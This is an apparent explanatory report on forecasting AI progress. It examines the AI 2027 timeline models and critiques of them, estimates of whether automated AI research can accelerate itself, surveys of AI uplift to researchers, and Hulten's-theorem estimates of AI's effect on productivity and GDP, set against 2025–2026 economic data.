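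GATE is meant for comparing scenarios, and users can choose low, median or high values for the inputs. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a gap of four orders of magnitude between the two thresholds would take four years to cross, and a gap of two would take two years. Raising T by a factor of 100 would delay the whole transition by two years. These times change in the full model because automation affects how much people invest.

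### AI 2027: extending the time horizon

The AI Futures Project started from METR's time horizon instead of compute. In the timelines forecast published with AI 2027 in 2025, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic estimated the arrival date of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that could do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The simpler of their two methods extends the trend in the 80 per cent time horizon until it reaches a threshold, which Lifland set at ten years of human work and Jurkovic at a month and a half.

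The starting horizon was 15 minutes, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster gave a probability of about 40 per cent to a curve on which every doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, and a similar probability to steady doublings. The write-up contained almost no equations. The forum author titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out the formula for the accelerating curve from the code:

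$$H(t) = H_0\left(1-\frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ is the first doubling time, and α is the fraction by which the doubling time shrinks with each doubling, here 0.1. The term in brackets reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite when t = T₀/α, which is 45 months regardless of the starting horizon or the threshold.

The table applies the formula to Lifland's threshold, at 2,000 working hours a year. It leaves out any speed-up from AI helping with research.

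| 80% horizon at the start | Years if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Years if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| 15 seconds | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 19.5 | 3.7 |

An AI system that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would be useless, yet on the accelerating curve it would be less than eight months behind. When a Reddit user tried this starting value in the full simulation, which mixes several curves, the most common arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

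The model also speeds up research as AI improves, so the curve labelled "exponential" is super-exponential too. When titotal ran this part of the model backwards, the result implied that AI progress was already 66 per cent faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 per cent faster.

The critique's strongest evidence is a pair of three-parameter curves that fit METR's 11 data points about equally well. One reaches an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gives a horizon of a few months then. titotal then drew six curves, each based on a plausible reason to trust some data points more than others. Five of them reach Lifland's threshold, in mid-2026, late 2026, mid-2029, mid-2031 and 2035, and the sixth never reaches it.

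Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their second method, which first estimates when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the code instead used dates that each forecaster had entered himself. titotal at first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word because a table in the write-up listed those dates.

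### The reply and the changes

Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the comments and paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They dropped one of their arguments for acceleration and conceded that a graph they had shared widely did not come from the model. The graph showed new AI systems on the predicted trend, but Lifland said a correct version would have put them slightly above it.

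They kept the accelerating curve. They argued that forecasters should include every important influence and use judgment to estimate those without data. They also argued that going from tasks that take 100 years to tasks that take 1,000 should be much easier than going from one day to ten, because it requires few new skills. Even without that acceleration, they said, their other assumptions implied a more than 10 per cent chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

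titotal replied that on their curve the horizon would grow from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks, before counting any help from AI. Neither computing power nor data would change much in so short a time, and the model counts AI's help with research separately, so it is unclear what would cause such a jump.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* calls the critique valuable but argues that it sometimes demands too close a match with past data. This objection is reasonable for a period in which the causes of progress may change. But if the past is a poor guide, a good fit to METR's data cannot support the accelerating curve either. *The practical value of flawed models* defends using imperfect models but agrees that this curve lacked justification. Its author had already set the curve's probability to about zero when trying out the code.

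Lifland and Kokotajlo's argument justifies including some acceleration, but not the reduction of exactly 10 per cent per doubling that the original model used in every accelerating run. Lifland had already replaced that figure with a range in an update published on the website shortly before the critique. The update moved the median arrival of superhuman coders to 2029 or 2030, depending on the method, but still put the probability of their arriving by the end of 2027 at roughly 25 to 40 per cent.

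### The 2025 revision adds research taste

The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's model covers both when coding becomes automated and what happens afterward. Its forecast for full automation of coding is about three to five years later than the AI 2027 model's. The AI Futures Project attributes much of the difference to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated.

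In the model, AI automates coding first and then research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. Taste matters because, once coding is fast, compute for experiments becomes the main limit, and progress depends on how much researchers learn from each experiment.

Better taste improves algorithms, better algorithms add effective compute, and more effective compute gives AI better taste. Let m be the number of doublings of research taste that come with one doubling of effective compute. This loop accelerates without any other help if

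$$m > \beta$$

where β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The condition has the same form as λ > β, the test for automated research with fixed compute, but it concerns the quality of AI researchers instead of their number. The model thus gives a partial answer to Ord's complaint that nobody has modelled AI becoming smarter, although it represents only one skill.

With Lifland's inputs, the condition holds in 38 per cent of runs, and the median run takes five years to get from automated coding to superintelligence. Lifland's own median estimate is two years and Kokotajlo's is one and a half. These are personal judgments, which differ from the simulation's output because they also weigh considerations outside the model.

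The new version still depends heavily on the shape of the horizon curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) highlights the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which determines whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier. Changing this input alone could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The note suggests that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the factor precisely. METR's measurements have also been least reliable for very long tasks, where the competing curves differ most.

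The simpler model in the note omits the factor and relies on rough estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers' work. It predicts 99 per cent automation of AI research in about 2032. It treats taste and engineering as a single skill, so METR uses it only to estimate when automation arrives, not how fast AI improves afterwards.

### How to find the assumption that matters most

These simulations contain many equations, but one assumed number can still determine most of the answer. To look for it, change one input at a time across the range its authors consider plausible, hold the others fixed, and write down the result. Davidson and Epoch AI provide online versions of their models for this, and the simple AI 2027 curve needs only a calculator. Here is the time to Lifland's threshold again, starting from 15 minutes:

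| Reduction in each successive doubling time | Years to the threshold |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.1 |
| 5% | 4.2 |
| 10% | 3.1 |
| 20% | 1.8 |

Raising the reduction from zero to 20 per cent brings the forecast forward by more than four years. At a reduction of 10 per cent, replacing Lifland's threshold with Jurkovic's, which is 80 times lower, brings it forward by eight months. The reduction therefore affects the forecast far more than the two forecasters' disagreement over what a superhuman coder must be able to do.

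Another useful test is to give the model an absurd value for an input that should matter, such as a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. If the forecast barely changes, it depends very little on the data used to set that input.

Running a simulation thousands of times does not replace these checks. The original AI 2027 model drew many of its inputs at random but kept the 10 per cent reduction fixed, so the spread of its results left out one of the largest uncertainties. The shape of a curve can matter as much as any number in it, and a reader can test the shape only by trying a different equation.

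Some inputs cannot sensibly be varied on their own. If full automation needs only 100,000 times as much effective compute as the largest training run so far, the compute gap between automating 20 per cent and 100 per cent of tasks cannot be a factor of a million, or AI could already do 20 per cent of them. Davidson therefore linked the two inputs in his random runs and redrew any combination that implied AI could already automate more than 1 per cent of the economy. This lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude and shortened the takeoff by about a year.

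## Estimating whether the research feedback is strong enough

Every model of automated research contains a few elasticities that determine whether progress speeds itself up. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate them from data available by mid-2026. They rearranged their condition for self-sustaining acceleration into a product of three quantities:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effect of capability on research effort} \times \text{effect of efficiency on capability} > 1$$

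Research effort here combines human researchers, AI researchers and the compute for experiments. The return to research is the ratio λ/β from Jones's equation. If algorithmic efficiency has grown at a steady rate, this ratio equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both growth rates are hard to measure.

### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually compute it as the progress that growth in training compute does not explain, much as economists compute total factor productivity. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 230 language models and found gains of roughly 20,000-fold in nine years, or threefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, about a fifth of the total came from the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Later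 estimates are higher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, or about sixfold a year, and the highest figure that Cunningham and colleagues collected is tenfold.

A remainder of this kind includes the effects of anything that grew along with compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead ran experiments in which they removed improvements from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. The improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain in total, and published estimates suggested less than another tenfold from methods they had not tested. The combined gain is less than 100-fold at small scale, far short of 20,000-fold.

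Much of the difference seems to come from improvements that help large training runs more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. When they extrapolated to later and larger training runs, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data made up 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct, again on a logarithmic scale. But the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the result relies on a very long extrapolation.

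If they are right, part of what looks like a return to research is really a return to compute. Algorithmic progress would then slow if compute stopped growing, which matters because the condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds compute fixed. Cunningham and colleagues take from this work a rate of algorithmic progress of 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs and 1.5-fold for small ones.

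### What research inputs yield

Growth in research effort is an average of the growth in each input, weighted by how much laboratories spend on it. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips 3.3-fold. They use threefold for research effort as a whole. The staff figures include people who do no research, and nobody outside the companies knows what they spend on running AI researchers. That spending may have become important, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

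Other estimates of the return measure research input only by the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues report results from Ho and Whitfill (2025), who compared progress in three subfields of AI with the number of researchers publishing in them. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 per cent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only one of the three lies entirely above 1. An earlier survey of such methods by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho also found mixed evidence. Chan and colleagues think growth in compute could have made the estimates too high, for the reason Gundlach and colleagues give, and leaving out improvements made after pretraining could have made them too low.

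Knowing the return, the ratio of λ to β, would not be enough to determine how fast progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. If AI did all the research, each doubling of efficiency would then take 76 per cent as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times as fast within about 17 months. But a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, whereas growth economists usually assume that duplicated effort makes the gain smaller than that. With λ at 0.6 and the same ratio of λ to β, the same method gives about 37 months for progress to become ten times as fast. Efficiency would also have to rise a millionfold by then, instead of about 360-fold, so it is more likely to reach some limit first.

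### Whether researchers can replace compute

These calculations assume that a shortage of compute for experiments does not hold back a growing number of AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to test this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

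Their method relies on prices. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the period. If the two inputs can easily replace each other, companies should have used far more compute per employee as a result. For example, if compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, companies use 100 times as much compute per employee when the elasticity of substitution is 2, but only about three times as much when it is 0.5.

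Whitfill and Wu's basic version gives an elasticity of 2.58, so researchers and compute replace each other easily. Their second version counts experiments instead of raw compute and assumes that useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, so an experiment becomes more expensive even while computation gets cheaper. It gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

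If the elasticity is above 1, automated research can accelerate on fixed compute if λ is greater than β, as before. If the elasticity is below 1, automated research can keep accelerating only if old ideas make new ones so much easier to find that human researchers alone would already have caused an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is very reliable. The companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the same company and year implies that experiments and other research used nine times as much compute as final training runs. The fixed ratio weakens the second estimate most, because it means that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed in the data.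 The first estimate falls to 0.89, below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently.

A direct experiment would be better. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams random amounts of staff and compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

### The 2026 calibration

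Cunningham and colleagues put the pieces together despite these gaps. Efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so the return to research is 1. For the effect of efficiency on capability, they use the relation between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Multiplying compute by about 2.7 goes with 6.5 more points, and they assume that better algorithms help as much as more compute. The condition then becomes

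$$1 \times \text{gain in research effort per index point} \times 6.5 > 1$$

so each extra point has to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent.

To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave researchers no measurable help when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in output, which works out to about 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold.

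The conclusion depends on inputs that nobody knows well. The variations below are simple arithmetic using the same formula, and Cunningham and colleagues did not publish them.

| Growth of efficiency per year | Growth of research effort per year | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (their case) | 3-fold | 15% |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 18% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 15% |
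| 3-fold | 4.3-fold | 20% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year and the growth of inputs is unchanged, the reported 9 per cent exceeds the threshold, and AI progress would already be sustaining its own acceleration. A twofold uplift would lower the gain to about 4 per cent a point and restore the original conclusion, as would faster growth in research effort. In the last row, a tenth of research spending goes on running AI researchers, whose number grows 100-fold a year.

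The tenfold figure also fits badly with the rest of the calibration. At 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold gain, tenfold better algorithms would add 15 points a year. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which would add about 10 more, for a total of about 25. The best score has risen by only about 14 points a year since September 2024. To match that, each 2.7-fold gain would have to add about 3.7 points instead of 6.5, which would raise the threshold back to 13 per cent. This check is rough, because estimates of training compute since 2024 are uncertain, but it is a reason not to change one input without adjusting the others.

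In a note published by METR, two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Chan and colleagues read it as evidence that the gains from AI have not yet reached the threshold, though the gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

### What the uplift figures measure

The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes a March 2026 poll of 130 members of the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases. The poll also concerned a different model from the one Cunningham and colleagues used for the 16-point gap.

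METR's studies suggest smaller gains. Its 2025 trial found that AI tools from early that year made experienced open-source developers less productive. In its 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or roughly 2 to 4 per cent for each of the 16 points. The trial measured ordinary software development with tools that are now old, and the survey relied on workers' own estimates, which can be too high, as earlier METR research found. The two studies used different methods and participants, so comparing their results does not show how much AI improved in between.

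Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Faster coding also doesn't speed up the rest of the job. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

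The calibration has a similar problem, because the uplift applies to people's work while the condition concerns all research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has a weight of one third in research effort, a fourfold uplift raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent a point, which is below every threshold in the table.

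Averaging over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. If output doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average gain would still be 9 per cent a point, but the average over the last four would be 19 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, so a past average is a poor guide to when AI will cross the threshold.

Spending provides another check. Cunningham and colleagues infer from an older study of how far extra computation at run time can replace training that one more index point is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. How much this adds to research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running them. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, a laboratory would have to spend about half of its research budget this way if the true figure is 30 per cent, and all of it if the figure is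 15 per cent. The estimate is out of date and combines two studies of different tasks, but the uncertainty would narrow greatly if a laboratory published this share of its budget.

Direct tests avoid the problem of self-reports but cover small parts of research. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to speed the code up. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the Mythos Preview result does not mean that real training became 52 times as fast.

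Anthropic also tested judgment by asking Claude models what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64 per cent of cases. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

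Uplift can also grow in two ways that a survey would not distinguish. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models them separately. Better technology lets the same compute supply more AI research, and it shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. Tasks in this model have an elasticity of substitution below 1, so the first effect helps less and less while some tasks still need people. Two laboratories could report the same fourfold uplift but have very different prospects if different effects produced it.

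### Why early gains may run out

Many researchers report that AI agents can improve on the best existing methods, but the improvements soon stop. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains this by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks faster than people do, but it reaches only the lower branches, while people can reach all the apples.

Let h be the share of improvements within an agent's reach. Spending x_A on agents and x_H on people finds improvements at rates r_A and r_H, and the share still undiscovered is

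$$h\,e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-h)\,e^{-r_H x_H}$$

Suppose agents can reach 40 per cent of the improvements and find them ten times as cheaply as people do.

| Units of money spent | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 40% | 39% |
| 20 | 40% | 86% |

A test that stopped after one unit of spending would make the agents look far better than people. In this example, a laboratory does best to spend the first 1.8 units on agents and everything after that on people. The agents produce a one-time jump, after which people make progress at the same proportional rate as before. Running the agents a second time adds little, since they have already found most of what they can find.

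This differs from the usual models, in which better AI either multiplies what researchers produce or adds researchers of human ability. Those models describe the state of technology with one number. Cunningham and Shetty track easy and hard improvements separately, so two equally efficient algorithms can leave an agent very different amounts of work to do. An algorithm that only people have worked on may still have many easy improvements left.

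Their examples fit the pattern. In March 2026 an agent set up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 worked, and together they cut the training time by about 11 per cent. Karpathy called the improvements real but not groundbreaking. In the public contest to speed up NanoGPT, two contributions from AI systems saved about 1 per cent each, while one human invention, a new method for adjusting a model during training, saved 21 per cent. METR's own test on NanoGPT, in which the agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars, also fits the pattern. Cunningham and Shetty put the value of agents on such problems at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another, so the figure is rough.

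The model leaves out several things that could sustain the gains. Human discoveries may let an agent make improvements it couldn't make before, AI also speeds up people's work, and new models arrive often enough that separate jumps could merge into steady progress. The model also leaves out experiments' need for compute, which would slow progress.

If better algorithms also extend the reach of AI agents, the agents' gains could lead to further gains by letting them find improvements that were previously beyond them. Cunningham and Shetty find that this continues without human help only if improvements are dense enough just above the current limit. For example, if the improvements found by one generation of AI extend the next generation's reach by 10 units, the improvements newly within reach must extend it by more than another 10. If they extend it by only 8, and the next ones by 6.4, progress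 dies out. A laboratory could check which case it is in by running each new model on code that its predecessor could no longer improve, and recording whether the extra gain grows or shrinks from one generation to the next.

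## From AI capability to measured output

Faster AI research affects the rest of the economy only when people use the resulting systems to produce something. Cunningham and colleagues need to know how much GDP rises when AI becomes more capable, but they find little direct evidence. AI's measured contribution to output is still small compared with its measured capabilities. Economists who want a figure for the next ten years therefore usually estimate AI's savings on individual tasks and add them up.

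### Hulten's theorem

They do the sum with a rule named after Charles Hulten, who published it in 1978. For a small change,

$$\text{gain in productivity} \approx \text{cost share of the affected tasks} \times \text{fall in their cost}$$

If tasks that make up 5 per cent of all costs become 10 per cent cheaper, total factor productivity rises by about 0.5 per cent. The same multiplication applies to losses. In an example from *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), a technology that accounts for 20 per cent of spending becomes 10 per cent less productive, and output falls by 2 per cent.

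The rule contains no elasticity of substitution. When oven time becomes slightly cheaper, a bakery uses a little more of it and a little less labour. The bakery had already chosen the cheapest mix at the old prices, so adjusting the mix slightly saves almost nothing beyond what the lower price itself saves.

Productivity improvements in single industries can add up to a larger improvement in the whole economy because industries supply each other, as *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) explains. Suppose a mill sells flour for 40 to a bakery, which sells bread for 100, and bread is the economy's only final product. A mill that is 1 per cent more productive makes bread 0.4 per cent cheaper, and a bakery that is 1 per cent more productive makes it 1 per cent cheaper. These weights add up to 1.4 because the flour counts twice, once in the mill's sales and once in the bakery's.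 Estimates for AI usually avoid this double counting by measuring each task's share of GDP.

### Two estimates from the same rule

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the rule to the coming decade. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same rule with their own reading of the evidence and got a result almost ten times as high.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
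|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could help with | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs in those tasks | 57% | 57% | 1 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |

Spread over ten years, the gains are about 0.07 and 0.68 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel give a full range of 0.07 to 1.24 points.

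The largest difference is in the first row. The lower figure comes from a study that rated whether language models could greatly shorten particular tasks. The higher one comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. That study does not weight tasks by their share of GDP, but Aghion and Bunel assume that weighting would give a similar figure.

The 23 per cent in the second row is an estimate of the share of computer vision work that US firms could profitably automate at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel assume the cost of computing falls by 22 per cent a year, which raises the share to about 50 per cent after ten years. The 23 per cent figure is the most outdated input, because a ten-year forecast should not assume that the price of AI never falls. Changing only this input would raise the lower estimate from 0.7 to about 1.5 per cent over the decade.

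The savings in the third row are also dated, because they come from trials of early chatbots and coding assistants. In one trial, customer service workers became 14 per cent more productive in the first month and about 25 per cent more productive after three. Today's systems can work through much longer tasks. However, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) points out that most of this evidence concerns tasks that are relatively easy for AI. Gains on work that depends heavily on context may be smaller.

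These trials also differ in what they measure. Producing 40 per cent more per hour cuts the labour cost of each unit by 29 per cent, while taking 40 per cent less time per unit cuts it by 40 per cent and raises hourly output by 67 per cent. The difference is negligible for gains of 1 or 2 per cent.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) projects that better models will make workers 175 per cent more productive at the affected tasks. It multiplies this by 19.9 per cent of tasks and a labour share of 57 per cent to get a gain of 19.9 per cent over ten years. This treats the productivity gain as a cost saving, but no cost can fall by 175 per cent. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much cuts the labour cost of each unit by 64 per cent, and using that figure instead gives a gain of 7.2 per cent. The calculation also ignores whether using AI is cost-effective.

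Most other estimates are close to or above Aghion and Bunel's. SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* describes a version of the framework that treats each industry separately and considers slow, medium and fast adoption. It gives 0.4 to 1.3 points a year for countries such as the United States and 0.2 to 0.8 for countries such as Italy and Japan, which have fewer of the industries that AI affects most. According to *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic used the same framework with data on how people use Claude and estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points. Haskel and Corrado cite a review in which forecasts for labour productivity range from 0.12 to 3.5 points a year.

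### Where the rule fails

Hulten's theorem describes small changes. As an example of a large one, suppose that by the end of 2030 AI has taken over tasks that now make up 20 per cent of all costs, and does them at a tenth of the present cost. The theorem gives a gain of 0.2 × 0.9, or 18 per cent.

The results of the task model with weak links depend on the elasticity of substitution (σ) and on whether the workers and machines no longer needed for these tasks find equally productive work elsewhere. If they stay, they produce ten times as much of the same thing.

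| Fall in the cost of the affected tasks | Hulten's theorem | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves freely | σ = 0.5, everyone moves freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 18% | 10% | 28% | 34% |
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 38% | 56% |

In the first row, all four methods agree to within about a tenth of a percentage point. In the second, they give gains of 10 to 34 per cent. Spread over the four years from the start of 2027, that adds 2.4 to 7.6 per cent a year to ordinary growth. When there are weak links, the rule overstates the gain if workers stay where they are and understates it if they move into the tasks that hold output back.

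The table also shows that Acemoglu's estimate is low because of his inputs, not because of the theorem. Those inputs imply that AI affects 4.6 per cent of the economy and cuts costs there by about 15 per cent, a change small enough for the rule to work well. Someone who expects much more from AI has to dispute those inputs or point to effects that the calculation leaves out.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* takes the second approach and objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but sets aside its most important channels, including new tasks. A service that does not exist yet has a cost share of zero, so the rule gives it no weight, however valuable it later becomes. After electrification, for example, the economy had new products such as cinemas and refrigerators, as well as cheaper versions of what factories already made.

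AI can also raise output by making researchers more productive. Cheaper production raises output once, and growth then returns to its old rate, but the effect of more productive research can last much longer. Aghion and Bunel leave this effect out of their estimate and say it is hard to quantify. They compare it to better glass polishing, which led to microscopes and the discovery of germs. They also note that AI can propose millions of new materials, but someone still has to make and test them.

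Investment adds to the gain, because better technology makes it worthwhile for firms to buy more machines. If capital's share of income is one third, a 0.7 per cent rise in total factor productivity eventually raises output by about 1.05 per cent. BNP Paribas reports that Acemoglu's own figure for GDP is 1.1 per cent.

Jones and Tonetti show that if automation proceeds smoothly, firms hand a task to machines when machines and people cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machines improve faster than the people did. A survey of cost savings soon after adoption would miss most of it.

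### What the figures show so far

Official US data neither establish nor rule out a moderate effect of AI. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter. It grew by 2.1 per cent over the year to that quarter, the figure in the headline of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth has averaged 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019.

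That improvement of 0.7 points happens to match Aghion and Bunel's estimate, but it started three years before ChatGPT's release and covers the pandemic. Productivity growth has not followed AI's progress since ChatGPT's release either, falling from 3.2 per cent in 2024 to 2.3 per cent in 2025, according to revised figures reported in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*.

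Productivity growth in a single quarter is very weak evidence of AI's effect. The Bureau revised its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 up from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent. It revised the first-quarter estimate down from 0.8 to 0.3 per cent, as Quartz (2026) reported. An effect of 0.07 points a year would be undetectable in such data, and even one of 0.7 points would take years to distinguish from other influences on productivity.

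Researchers have therefore asked firms directly. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 per cent of firms were using AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year. That rate lies between the two estimates from Hulten's theorem, but those estimates are for total factor productivity across the whole economy, while the executives were describing their own firms and may have meant output per worker.

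The survey also shows that adoption can be high while use is light. Executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if it doubled what they got done in that time, it would add less than 4 per cent to their output in a 40-hour week. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports responses from November 2025 to January 2026, so they do not cover the systems released later in 2026.

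Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, put similar questions to nearly 750 American executives and found large differences between firms. A column on the survey, published by the Japanese research institute RIETI, argues that direct questions are useful because ordinary company data also reflect many shocks besides AI. But executives also have to separate AI's effects from those shocks when they answer, usually without a comparison group.

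Software should be one of the first industries where AI has a large effect on output, since AI writes code well. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Releases would rise by 30 per cent if writing code made up about 36 per cent of the work behind each one and became 2.8 times as fast, while the rest of the work did not speed up. Deciding what to build, reviewing the code and finding users would then be the weak links that limit output.

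Some benefits of AI never enter GDP. Cunningham and colleagues cite online experiments in which people stated how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots for a time. The value to users substantially exceeded the revenue of the companies that provide the chatbots. Low measured output is therefore weak evidence that AI is of little use to people, though it is still good evidence about output.

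### Spending on data centres

AI can raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive, because building a data centre counts as output whether or not anybody uses it. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre in the United States, including $6 billion on imported chips. Statisticians subtract the imports, so GDP rises by $4 billion. If the builders would otherwise have put up offices of the same value, GDP does not rise.

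This spending is now large enough to affect the national figures. HeadTopics' *米国2026年7-9月期GDP改定値、AI関連消費と設備投資で4.3%増に上方修正* reports that US business investment grew at an annual rate of 21.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. The government raised its estimate of GDP growth for that quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent, mainly because of AI-related investment and consumption. The 3.6 per cent figure in the productivity release predates this revision, so it will probably rise too.

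Once a data centre is running, it adds to the country's capital stock. If AI investment made that stock 3 per cent larger, output per hour would be about 1 per cent higher, with no change in total factor productivity. Hulten's theorem concerns total factor productivity, but the quarterly figures measure output per hour, so anyone testing the estimates above against those figures has to subtract the contribution of capital first.

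### Why the gains may come late

Firms took decades to benefit from electricity. Aghion and Bunel describe how early electric factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, in which a single shaft turned all the machines. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work only in the 1910s, when each machine had its own small motor. Productivity in Europe then grew by 3.1 per cent a year between 1921 and 1932, up from 1.8 per cent before the First World War. In the United States, computers and the internet coincided with a smaller rise in annual productivity growth, from 1.4 to 2.2 per cent.

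Aghion and Bunel use these increases, 1.3 and 0.8 points, as another forecast for AI. They also suggest that a thirty-year delay, counted from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, would put the gains in the 2020s. That date depends on the starting point, and counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put the gains in 2052.

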